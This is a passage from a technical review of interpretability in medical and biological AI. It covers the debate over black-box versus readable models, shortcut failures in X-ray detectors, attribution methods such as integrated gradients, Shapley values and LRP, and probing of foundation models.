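In a 2019 paper that Hatherley and colleagues summarise, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called the trade-off between accuracy and understanding a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful variables, such as age or a laboratory value. She argued that simple models can perform about as well as neural networks on such data once it is suitably prepared. A readable model may even end up more accurate, because its developers can see what went wrong and process the data better. She would keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions unless someone has shown that no readable model can match them.

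London and Rudin therefore disagree partly about the burden of proof. London wants evidence of a benefit before anyone gives up accuracy, while Rudin wants evidence of a loss before anyone gives up readability. The type of data matters too. A developer could compare the blood model with a readable formula based on fragment lengths on the same patients within days. Readable models are harder to build for raw images and long DNA sequences, because a single pixel or letter means little by itself. Rudin and a co-author pointed to image models that developers had made more readable without losing much accuracy, but Babic and colleagues still expected losses on such data.

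Hatherley and colleagues defend readable models, even less accurate ones, because patients benefit only if clinicians respond well to the output. People tend to reject algorithms they perceive as opaque, even after seeing them perform well. Suppose an opaque model detects 90 of 100 cancers and doctors act on 60% of its correct warnings, while a readable model detects 80 and doctors act on 80% of its correct warnings. The opaque model leads to treatment for 54 patients and the readable one for 64.

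These numbers are invented, and readability can also have the opposite effect. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a 2020 talk by Ghassemi, describes an experiment in which people were less likely to catch a transparent model's obvious errors than the same errors by a black box. So readability could make doctors follow a model more often whether it is right or wrong. A trial that measured patients' outcomes would capture both effects. Hatherley and colleagues' objection is strong against accuracy figures from a test set, but much weaker against the trials London wanted. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, also judges opacity by whether it undermines performance in new settings and joint decisions by clinicians and machines. Of the remedies he compares, he considers models that are readable by design more promising than reliabilism or post-hoc explanation.

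Mangalam and Kiyono give a broader defence of understanding. They separate three properties of a method:

- interpretability, meaning that people can read its reasoning;
- mechanistic validity, meaning that it captures a real biological process;
- interrogability, meaning that people can probe its behaviour even if they cannot read it.

A method can have any of these without the others. Their example of a readable method with doubtful validity is the correction doctors apply to the QT interval, a measurement on a heart tracing that shortens as the heart beats faster. Bazett's formula divides the interval by the square root of the time between beats, and Fridericia's divides it by the cube root. For an interval of 340 milliseconds at 100 beats a minute, Bazett's formula gives 439 milliseconds and Fridericia's gives 403. Any medical student can follow both formulas, but clinicians often accept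 the machine's figure without knowing which formula produced it, and in those cases the formula's readability doesn't protect patients.

Mangalam and Kiyono also consider the hardest case for their position. Model A predicts cardiac arrest from five physiological variables with a sensitivity of 75%. Model B combines hundreds of variables in ways nobody can fully interpret, and reaches 85%. Among 1,000 patients about to have an arrest, B would warn of 100 more. Mangalam and Kiyono would accept B if developers had seriously tried and failed to build an equally good readable model, if testers had probed B's behaviour, and if the gain were large. They suspect that developers rarely make the attempt, because black boxes are quicker to build. That may be true, but using A would still leave those 100 patients without a warning until someone improved it. Their argument about later failures is more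 persuasive. When a readable model fails in a new hospital, its developers can look for the faulty assumption, whereas they may have to retrain an opaque one without knowing what to change.

### Cases in which accuracy misled

The best-known failures are now history, since they predate most of today's foundation models. They still show which faults external validation can catch.

The oldest example is the pneumonia model that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers had used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for a standard statistical model. (AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who has the outcome higher than a random patient who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.) Another program,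 which learned readable rules from the same data, produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors recognised that this was because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. The researchers decided against using the network because it might have learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody had noticed.

External validation would probably have missed this fault, because other hospitals also give asthmatic patients extra care and the prediction would have held up there. London argued that the prediction was correct, since asthmatic patients really did die less often under standard care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed care. He is right about the prediction, but the researchers had built the model to make that decision. A trial that sent patients home on the model's advice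 could have exposed the danger, but only by harming some of them. Reading the rule exposed it without harming anyone, although it took a doctor's knowledge to see what was wrong with the rule.

Caruana's team then built a readable model in which doctors could inspect and correct the effect of each variable. London described such models as less accurate than the network, while Mangalam and Kiyono write that such models matched black-box performance. The published figures support the second account, since both models scored about 0.86, but nobody tested the readable model side by side with the original network.

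A related fault is choosing the wrong thing to predict. Mangalam and Kiyono recall a widely used algorithm that estimated patients' health needs from the cost of their care and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. Testers in another hospital could have found its predictions accurate if they had compared them with costs. To find the fault, they would have needed to compare the predictions with measures of illness, which requires no access to the algorithm's internals.

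External validation worked much better for the pneumonia detectors that John Zech and colleagues tested in 2018, revealing a problem without anyone looking inside the models. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a health care network in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of those from the NIH. A model trained on images from both places scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

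It did not reveal the cause. To investigate, the researchers trained a network to tell the two sources apart, and it was correct more than 99.9% of the time. They also calculated that ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would give an AUROC of 0.861. These results show that the images contain information identifying the hospital and that a detector could improve its score by using it. They are only indirect evidence that the pneumonia detector did so.

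Alex DeGrave and colleagues found a more extreme case in 2021. Developers of COVID-19 detectors had often taken X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected people from another, so a detector could use any difference between the collections to tell the two groups apart. DeGrave's team trained a detector this way, and it scored about 0.99 on held-back images but about 0.70 on images from elsewhere. The team then found that it relied on, among other things, text markers near the edges of the images and the position of the patient's shoulders.

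External validation also revealed most of this failure, but DeGrave and colleagues warned that it won't always, because some shortcuts work in new hospitals too. For example, many hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A detector that recognised portable X-rays could score well at all of these hospitals and still miss early disease in patients well enough to walk in.

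The same weakness has turned up in foundation models. In January 2025, Edwin de Jong, Eric Marcus and Jonas Teuwen examined ten such models for tissue slides, whose appearance varies with each laboratory's staining. All ten strongly represented the hospital a slide came from, and only one represented biological properties more strongly, by a small margin. When a classifier built on the models' embeddings mistook one cancer for another, the cause tended to be similar-looking slides from the same hospital. This pattern suggests that the hospital signal affected the predictions.

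External validation could catch the fault in any one classifier if the new hospitals had a different mix of cancers. But developers build many classifiers on one foundation model, and each would need its own test with slides from several hospitals. De Jong and colleagues could warn all of these developers at once by examining the embeddings.

### The purposes that validation serves

Mangalam and Kiyono write that people could have predicted such failures if they had been able to read the models' reasoning. Their claim fits the asthma case best. For Zech's detector, testing on a second hospital's images was enough to reveal a problem, and a hospital that only had to decide whether to buy the software could have done so without investigating further.

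Validation can therefore justify using a model for a fixed task, on patients like those in the tests, if everyone agrees what to do with the result. If a trial has shown that patients do better with a screening program that refers them to a specialist above a certain score, an explanation adds little. The hospital still has to repeat the checks when its scanners, patients or treatments change. Whether validation is enough also depends on how much the software does by itself. In a review of the arguments, Blackman finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022), in *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, would let the required explanation vary with the risk and the clinical situation.

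A model can predict an outcome accurately without showing what would change it. If a model predicts readmission to hospital from a missing blood test, ordering the test may not help the patient. Nor can a patient learn why an insurer refused to pay for her treatment from the fact that the insurer's software is right in 95% of cases. Babic and colleagues have doubts about explanations, but they want readable models where software rations a scarce treatment, such as a program that decides which patients with kidney damage get a limited number of dialysis machines. They would accept some loss of accuracy there because people should be able to know the rule in advance.

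Developers who have to repair a model need to know which signal caused its errors, and a lower score in Indiana does not identify it. Biologists who want to learn from a model need to know even more about its internals, since a protein model could predict every known binding site without giving them any idea why proteins bind there. Babic and colleagues accept even approximate explanations as a source of hypotheses for researchers. A wrong hypothesis can waste months in the laboratory, but experiments should show that it is wrong before it affects a patient.

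## Attribution: finding which inputs a prediction rests on

Attribution divides the credit for one output among the inputs. Developers often start with it when looking for a faulty signal, as do biologists looking for hypotheses. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* that post-hoc methods of this kind dominate in clinical AI. Credit can reasonably be divided in several ways, so two methods can explain the same prediction differently.

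### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The gradient of an output f with respect to an input xᵢ, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which f changes when xᵢ alone changes slightly. Software computes it for all the inputs at once by working backwards through the layers. In a linear formula like the last layer of the blood model, s = 0·m + 3·q − 1, each input's gradient is its coefficient. Multiplying the gradient by the input's value gives that input's contribution to s, which is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 for the share of unusual fragments (q) and 0 × 0.7 = 0 for methylation (m). Developers apply the same multiplication, called gradient × input, to whole networks.

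The gradient can be a poor measure of an input's importance in a neural network because the network's response can level off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although it is the only input and raised the output from 0 to 1. A model that detects heart attacks might respond this way to troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. If the model's score stops rising once troponin passes a certain level, troponin would get no credit in patients above that level.

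Grad-CAM produces most of the coloured heat maps in papers on medical images. It was designed for convolutional networks, which pass small pattern detectors over an image. Each detector k produces a coarse grid Aᵏ that records how strongly its pattern appeared in each part of the image. Grad-CAM then takes three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the disease score y with respect to every cell of every grid in the last convolutional layer.
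2. Average these gradients over the Z cells of each grid to get a weight for the detector: wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Add up the weighted grids and set negative totals to zero: H = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ).

Software stretches H to the size of the image and overlays it in colour. The overlay is coarse. In a common design, the last layer divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and a small nodule may fill only part of one. The third step also discards evidence against the disease, so a radiologist cannot see which regions lowered the score.

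### Integrated gradients and the reference input

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with responses that level off. The method starts from a reference input x′ that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image, and changes it gradually into the real input x. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance the input has moved:

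IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real input. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over 20 to 300 steps. In the example where the output levels off, the gradient is 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and 0 as x goes from 1 to 2. The average gradient is therefore 0.5, and the attribution to x is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

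Completeness determines the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. For example, f = x₁·x₂ outputs 6 at (2, 3). From the reference (0, 0), the path runs through the points (2α, 3α). The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages 1.5 along the path. Multiplying this by the change in x₁, which is 2, gives x₁ an attribution of 3. The gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁, which averages 1, and multiplying this by the change in x₂, which is 3, gives x₂ an attribution of 3 as well.

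If the path starts from (1, 0) instead, where the output is also 0, it runs through (1 + α, 3α). The average gradient for x₁ is still 1.5, but x₁ moves by only 1, so its attribution is 1.5. The average gradient for x₂ is also 1.5, and x₂ moves by 3, so its attribution is 4.5. The output changes by 6 from either starting point, but the share attributed to x₁ falls from a half to a quarter.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to choose a reference at which the output is near zero. Both references here satisfy that advice, so choosing between them requires another criterion. Suppose x₁ is the activity of a gene, with 1 as its normal level, and x₂ is the dose of a drug. The reference (0, 0) compares the patient with someone whose gene is switched off, and (1, 0) compares her with an untreated person whose gene is normal. A doctor would probably want the comparison with the untreated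 person. If a paper reports integrated gradients without stating the reference input, readers can't tell which comparison the attributions describe.

If the reference image is black, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for any black pixel, so that pixel gets no credit, however the model uses it. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and air looks dark on a chest X-ray. The pixels that show it could therefore get almost no credit even if the model relies on them.

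Single-cell work has a similar problem. *scMILD*, a method for finding the cells associated with a disease, scores genes in 50 steps from a reference cell in which every gene is at zero. No living cell looks like that, and the model was probably never trained on anything close to it. The method then takes the absolute value of each gene's score, so a gene that lowers a cell's association with the disease ranks as high as one that raises it by the same amount.

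### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are the inputs. The method starts from the reference, switches the inputs to their real values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

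S runs over all sets of inputs that leave out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, n is the total number of inputs, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their real values.

For f = x₁·x₂, the inputs can change from the reference (1, 0) to (2, 3) in two orders. If x₁ changes first, the output stays at 0, and x₂ then raises it to 6. If x₂ changes first, it raises the output to 3, and x₁ then adds another 3. The average contribution is 1.5 for x₁ and 4.5 for x₂, the same as with integrated gradients.

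Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of its inputs, at the point (1, 3) with the reference (0, 0). Integrated gradients give x₁ all the credit because it is the smaller input all along the path. Shapley values give each input half because the output rises only once both inputs have changed from 0. If a cell's growth depends on the scarcer of two nutrients, a biologist could defend either answer. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the preference is "somewhat subjective".

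There are n! possible orders for n inputs, or about 3.6 million for ten, so software such as SHAP uses approximations. Approximation is easier for a table of clinical measurements than for an image with thousands of pixels. Zeng and colleagues list mortality, sepsis risk and cancer treatment among SHAP's uses. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* (Yadav and Gupta, 2026) describes a model that predicts which melanoma patients will respond to a type of immunotherapy. SHAP scores pointed to features of the immune cells around the tumour and to measures of mutation.

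Computing Shapley values also requires running the model on inputs that mix real and reference values. One such input might combine an 80-year-old's age with the kidney function of a healthy young adult. The training data may have included no patient like this, but the model's output for this input still affects the scores of real patients. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such mixtures could distort the attributions.

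### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit hands its share, called relevance, to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. In its basic form the rule is

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ ] × Rₖ

where aⱼ is the activation of unit j, wⱼₖ is the weight from unit j to unit k in the next layer, and R is relevance. If a unit with relevance 5 received contributions of 6 and 4, it passes back 3 and 2. The total stays the same in every layer, so the scores of the inputs add up to the output that the investigator wanted to explain.

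LRP's basic rule does not suit every operation, so developers have written special rules for the attention and normalisation steps in transformers, the design behind most current foundation models. Sundararajan and colleagues object more fundamentally that two networks can compute the same output for every input and still get different LRP scores, because the scores depend on how each network is built. They think an attribution should depend only on the function a network computes. That requirement is reasonable for a doctor who wants to know what would have changed a prediction. For someone studying mechanisms, dependence on how the network is built is less clearly a fault, since networks that reach the same answer by different routes may need different explanations.

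### In-silico mutagenesis

DNA models permit a more direct method. In in-silico mutagenesis an investigator replaces one letter of the sequence at a time with each of the three other letters, runs the model again and records the change:

Δ(i, b) = f(x with letter b at position i) − f(x)

Testing every single-letter change to a DNA sequence of 1,000 letters takes 3,000 altered copies, because each letter can be replaced by three others. If the model predicts a gene's activity, and changes at eight neighbouring positions all lower the prediction, those positions may form a site where a protein binds to switch the gene on. A biologist can compare them with known binding sites or make the same changes in real cells.

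The method needs no artificial reference input. It compares two sequences that could both exist, and for a patient with a single changed letter, this is the comparison her doctor cares about. Its main weakness is that it misses redundancy. Suppose a gene switches on if either of two binding sites is intact. Changing a letter in one site does nothing because the other still works, so both sites score zero even though the gene needs at least one of them. Testing pairs of changes would reveal the redundancy, but a sequence of 1,000 letters has about 4.5 million such pairs.

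### Choosing a method

The type of data and the access to the model usually narrow the choice of attribution method. Computing time also matters. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* lists integrated gradients among the methods that take substantially longer than gradient × input.

| Method | What it requires | When to choose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
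| Gradient × input | One pass back through the network | For a quick first look | Misses inputs whose effect has levelled off |
| Grad-CAM | A convolutional network | For a rough location on an image | Coarse, and hides evidence against the disease |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients and a reference input | For many inputs, such as thousands of genes | Shares depend on the reference |
| Shapley values | Only inputs and outputs | For tables with tens of clinical variables | Slow, and uses unrealistic mixtures |
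| LRP | All the layers, and a rule for each kind | For transformers, if suitable rules exist | Scores depend on how the network is built |
| In-silico mutagenesis | Only inputs and outputs | For DNA and protein sequences | Misses redundant sites |

### Heat maps on chest X-rays

Medical papers often present a heat map as if it showed where the disease is. The best-known tests of that assumption, now several years old, compared heat maps with radiologists' markings. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight heat-map methods on two public collections of X-rays. One had 10,675 images, with outlines around any pneumothorax, and the other had 14,863, with boxes around any pneumonia. They trained networks to decide only whether the disease was present, then checked whether the heat maps fell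 inside the markings.

For the score, they treated each pixel's heat as a prediction that the pixel lay inside the marked area. They then measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. (Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marking, and recall is the share of the marking that the map highlights.)

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
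|---|---|---|
| Worst heat-map method (a smoothed form of integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best heat-map method (XRAI, which scores whole regions) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the markings on other patients' images | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| A separate network trained to mark the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average marking is the same for every patient and does not depend on the model, since it only reflects where the disease usually appears. It still beat every method except XRAI on the pneumonia images. On the pneumothorax images, Grad-CAM was not significantly better than the average marking, and ordinary integrated gradients was significantly worse. A black reference input could be one reason for the worse result.

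Arun and colleagues also trained the same network design twice from different random starting weights. On the pneumothorax images, the two networks' XRAI maps had a similarity of 0.643 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their maps from another method, SmoothGrad, had a similarity of only 0.176. Two networks trained to outline the disease reached 0.976. The team acknowledges that two networks need not have the same explanation, since they may rely on different pixels. A more serious problem is that several methods produced much the same maps after the team replaced the trained weights with random ones.

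*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) added a human benchmark based on radiologists' markings. The study, led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta, covered seven methods and ten conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the human benchmark for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes, as one would expect from its coarse grid. Its maps matched the radiologists' markings better when the model was more confident. Doctors would therefore tend to get the worst maps when the model is uncertain, which is when an explanation would be most useful.

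Both studies give good reasons not to use a heat map to locate disease, and Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained for that task instead. The studies provide weaker evidence about whether the maps are faithful to the model. A faithful map of DeGrave's COVID-19 detector would highlight the text markers the detector relied on, so it would score poorly against a radiologist's outline of the disease. Sundararajan and colleagues had already pointed out that such comparisons cannot distinguish a badly behaved model from a bad attribution method.

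More recent papers still rely on expert judgement. *PulmoX-Net* describes a new network for chest X-rays. Clinicians reviewed 100 of its Grad-CAM maps and found that 95 matched the expected region completely or partly. They rated the maps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. They also saw attention to artefacts in 9 maps, so at least 4 of the 100 must have highlighted an artefact and still counted as a complete or partial match. All 100 maps came from correct predictions, so the review does not show how the maps look when the network is wrong, and the ratings cover only plausibility.

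*MedicalPatchNet* instead builds the map into the model. The network scores small patches of the X-ray separately and combines the scores into a diagnosis. The map shows these scores, so it should be faithful down to the size of a patch, but the model cannot easily use relations between distant parts of the image. The highest-scoring patches may still not show disease, so the developers compare the maps with expert outlines, and do the same for maps from Grad-CAM and two related methods on a standard network.

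### Marker genes in single cells

Biologists who apply attribution to cells have no radiologist's outline to compare it with, so they often check whether the top genes already appear in the literature. *Machine learning–guided multimodal profiling defines perturbed immune states* does this for a model that tells cancer patients from healthy donors. Of the 40 genes that integrated gradients ranked highest, 22 were already known as prognostic markers in at least one of four cancers, and 7 more in other cancers. This overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how many of 40 randomly chosen immune genes would pass the same check, because researchers have linked a great many genes to the prognosis of some cancer.

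Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) made more careful comparisons in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, using about 61,000 blood cells of 4 main types and 22 subtypes, and about 61,000 brain cell nuclei of 7 types. They tested versions of scGPT and of Cell2Sentence, a language model adapted to read a cell as a list of gene names ordered from most to least active. They left these models unchanged and trained a small classifier on their last layer to name the cell type.

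Before interpreting any scores, the researchers tested which attribution method was most faithful to the model. They ranked the genes in each cell by attribution, altered them one after another starting with the most relevant, and tracked the model's output. Then they repeated this starting with the least relevant. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly the first time and slowly the second, so a larger difference between the two curves indicates a more faithful method. On the scGPT model for blood, the difference was about 5 for LRP, 0.27 for gradient × input and −1.58 for integrated gradients, compared with about 0 for a random ranking. Integrated gradients did worse than chance on this model but came close to LRP on the smallest Cell2Sentence model. A different reference input might have changed the result for integrated gradients. Even a method with good theoretical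 properties needs to be tested on the model being studied.

The team therefore used LRP instead of attention weights, which cover only one step of the computation. They checked whether LRP gave high relevance to marker genes, which biologists use to recognise cell types. For every model and task, LRP ranked these genes far higher than a ranking by activity did. Among the blood subtypes, the high-relevance genes also matched the markers better when the model named the cell correctly.

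This is fairly good evidence that the predictions rest on recognised markers. However, ranking genes by activity is a weak baseline, because some genes are highly active in almost every cell and so don't help to identify any particular cell type. Ranking genes by how much more active they are in one cell type than in the others would be a stronger baseline, but it would have had an unfair advantage because the team had used the same property to help select its list of markers.

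In a second analysis, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked at pairs of closely related T cell subtypes that share two marker genes. They split the relevance of the shared markers into a part from these genes alone and a part from their combination with other genes. The first part was close to zero, so the markers helped to tell the subtypes apart mainly in combination with other genes. Similarly, changing only x₁ or only x₂ from (0, 0) leaves the product x₁·x₂ at zero. An ordinary list of scores would not show this, because it gives each gene a single number.

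In Cell2Sentence, relevance was also concentrated at the start of the gene list, where the most active genes appear. The model may have responded to these genes' biology or simply to their position, and the relevance scores could not show which.

### A simulated gene network

Drug researchers would rather know what happens when a drug or an experiment changes one gene, which is harder to predict than a cell type. Genes regulate each other, so a change in one spreads to others, and nobody knows all the links in a real cell. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore simulated cells with 128 genes, each regulated by 10 others, and recorded every link. They trained scGPT from scratch on 8 million undisturbed cells, joined it to a second network called STATE, and trained the combination on about a million cells in which the simulation had raised or lowered one gene's activity.

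The combined model learned part of the task. It could usually distinguish the effects of different perturbations, and it predicted the 20 most affected genes better than a baseline that always gives the same average answer. But over all the genes, its typical error was larger than the baseline's, 0.855 against 0.606.

The team then measured how much relevance LRP assigned to the perturbation input, which identifies the gene that has changed. To check the scores, they removed this input. The correlation between predicted and actual effects fell from 0.506 to 0.035, and the relevance scores agreed well with the changes in the output (correlation 0.814). So the model did depend on the perturbation input, and the scores reflected this.

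For each perturbation they also calculated the share of total relevance that fell on that input. This share had a rank correlation of 0.897 with the quality of the prediction. Perturbations with large effects might both attract more relevance and be easier to predict, which could explain part of the correlation. After the team adjusted for the size, spread and sparsity of the predicted changes, the correlation was 0.666. Researchers can compute the share without knowing the right answer, so a low share could help them identify doubtful predictions. But so far the evidence comes from one model, in simulated cells like those it was trained on.

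Attribution was less successful at recovering which genes regulate which. The relevance of the perturbation input identified a gene's direct targets about as well as simply picking the genes with the largest predicted change. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tried the relevance of the changed gene's activity in an undisturbed cell. These scores matched the true network better than they matched any of 999 rewired networks, in which every gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing links but the links ran between different genes (p = 0.001). The match was still modest, and the scores did not show whether a link raised or lowered its target's activity.

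In practice a biologist knows only a few of the links, mostly those of genes that respond strongly. To imitate this, the team revealed only which of the six genes that changed most after each perturbation were direct targets. They then counted how many of these known targets were among the 20 genes with the highest scores. The scores easily beat two controls, one that replaced the targets with random genes and one that shuffled the perturbations, but they did not do significantly better on the true network than on the rewired ones.

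Suppose gene A switches on B, and B switches on C. Changing A strongly alters both B and C, so both get high scores. If the known link is A to B, the scores recover it. They also beat the random-gene control, because a random gene would probably not have responded. They beat the shuffling control too, because changing some other gene would have affected different genes. But if the network is rewired so that A is linked directly to C instead, the same scores recover that false link equally well.

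The result with the rewired networks therefore means that doing well on the sparse test does not show that the model has identified direct targets, because attribution scores can do well simply by favouring genes that respond strongly. The scores may still contain information about the wiring, since one set did beat the rewired networks when all the links were known. But biologists working with real cells nearly always know only some of the links. If a paper reports that attribution recovered known regulators and compares this only with random genes, it may have found only a list of responsive genes.

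### Searching cells by gene importance

Attribution can also be used to search data. In *Scoring gene importance by interpreting single-cell foundation models* (Nature Biotechnology, May 2026), Maxwell Gold and colleagues estimate how much each gene influences the embedding that a model gives a cell. The software, Genentech's *SIGnature*, includes precomputed scores for many published datasets. A biologist can enter a set of genes and search for the cells, tissues or diseases in which those genes most influence the embeddings, or score her own cells and compare them with the collection. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Foundation Model Attributions Reveal Shared Inflammatory Program Across Diseases*, which suggests the kind of question the developers have in mind.

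An ordinary search would look for cells where the genes are highly active. Searching by importance could do better when a gene is active in nearly every cell, or when a small amount of its product is distinctive. The marker results of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues give some reason to expect this. However, the scores explain a cell's embedding, not a diagnosis. A gene can shift the embedding because it marks a disease or because it reflects how a laboratory handled the tissue. SIGnature supports four kinds of single-cell model, so a biologist can check whether a result depends on one of them, though agreement between models is weaker evidence if they learned from the same flawed data.

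An embedding also mixes many properties, so a gene's high score does not show which of them the gene affected. *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (Claye, Marschall and colleagues, 2025) narrows this down by attributing single learned features, instead of whole embeddings, to the genes that activate them.

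## Probing: finding what information a model holds

Attribution traces a prediction back to the inputs but reveals little about what the layers in between represent. For example, a protein model receives only a string of amino acids, and a biologist may want to know whether its activations also carry information about the protein's shape. She can test this by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations and predicts a property she already knows. If the probe does well on new proteins, the activations carry information about that property. Probing therefore tests only the first of the four claims, that the model represents something.

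### How to train a probe

Suppose a hospital suspects that the blood model represents how long a sample stood before processing. It has records for 2,000 samples, half of which stood too long. An investigator would take five steps:

1. Choose a layer of the model, or several layers to compare.
2. Run every sample through the model without changing its weights, and save the layer's activations. If the layer produces one activation per token, average them or use a token that summarises the whole input.
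3. Split the samples into training, validation and test sets, keeping all the samples from one patient together. (With proteins, keep each family of related proteins together.)
4. Train a linear classifier on the training set to tell late samples from prompt ones, and use the validation set to choose the layer and the settings.
5. Measure the accuracy on the test set and compare it with a control.

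The classifier usually computes

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·a + b))

where a is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in a, w·a is the sum of the products, b is a constant and p is the predicted probability that the sample has the property. Training adjusts only w and b. For the earlier patient, with methylation m = 0.7 and a share of unusual fragments q = 0.6, a probe for high methylation might learn w = (10, 0) and b = −5, so that w·a + b = 2 and p is about 0.88.

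The choice of layer matters more than many researchers have assumed, and they usually take the last one. In *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of 13 protein models for up to 15 tasks. The last layer gave the best linear probe in only about 21% of 186 combinations of model and task. For properties of whole proteins, scores usually peaked at an intermediate layer and then fell, while for properties of single amino acids they rose almost to the last layer.

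Joeres and colleagues think this is because protein models train by predicting single amino acids, so their last layers specialise in that task. To test this, they fine-tuned one model on six other tasks, and its scores on those tasks generally rose from layer to layer. They used the same validation data to choose the best layers and to score them, so luck probably gave the other layers a small advantage over the last one, but luck would not produce such similar curves in so many models.

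*Intermediate Layers Encode Optimal Biological Representations in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Civale, Semeraro and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern using correlations instead of probes. In the model Tahoe-X1, a layer about 60% of the way through best preserved the order in which blood cells develop (correlation 0.76, against 0.58 in the last layer). The best layer for representing the effects of turning down genes in T cells was the first in resting cells and nearly the last in cells activated for 48 hours. A researcher who probes only one layer may therefore miss information held in other layers.

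### Why researchers prefer a weak probe

A neural network would often make a more accurate probe, but its success would be harder to interpret. No layer can contain more information about a sample than the input did. A large enough network, trained on the blood model's first layer, might learn to recognise late samples by itself, and its accuracy would then reflect its own training. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, so it succeeds only if the activations already hold the property in a form that a weighted sum can separate. The model's next layer also begins with weighted sums, so it could use the property in that form.

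Hewitt and Liang (2019) argued in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn a task as well as on the information in the model. They therefore compared probes to craftspeople, whereas earlier researchers had compared them to thermometers. When they tested probes for parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as neural networks but relied much less on their own ability to learn the task.

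A linear probe can miss information that a model holds in a more complicated form. If a disease occurs when m and q are both high or both low, no weighted sum of m and q separates the patients who have it from the others. So a linear probe's failure is weak evidence that information is absent, and anyone claiming absence should also try stronger probes. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) uses a neural network to probe scGPT's embeddings when comparing them with a much smaller model extracted from scGPT, so that an overly simple probe does not put the embeddings at a disadvantage. It also repeats the comparison over 12 splits, each of which holds out whole donors.

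### Selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's control measures how much a probe can achieve by memorising. The investigator trains the same kind of probe on random labels and computes

selectivity = accuracy on the real label − accuracy on randomly assigned labels

Suppose a probe on scGPT's activations for individual genes predicts with 90% accuracy whether a gene codes for a transcription factor, a protein that switches other genes on or off. For the control, the investigator flips a coin to assign each gene a random label, which stays the same in every cell. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes this procedure for words, where each word in the vocabulary keeps one random label throughout the text.

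If the probe reaches 85% on the coin flips, it can evidently memorise a label for each gene. Only its selectivity of 5 points is evidence that the activations contain information about transcription factors in general. A probe that scored 86% on the real label and 55% on the control would be less accurate but provide much better evidence, because its selectivity would be 31 points.

A five-point difference may also be noise. Its standard error is roughly 3 points with 200 independent test examples and about 1 point with 2,000.

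This control works only if the same genes appear in the training and test sets. If the investigator splits the data by gene, nothing can predict the coin flip for a new gene, so control accuracy falls to about 50% however powerful the probe is. The split already prevents the probe from memorising individual genes, and the investigator needs another control, such as a network with random weights.

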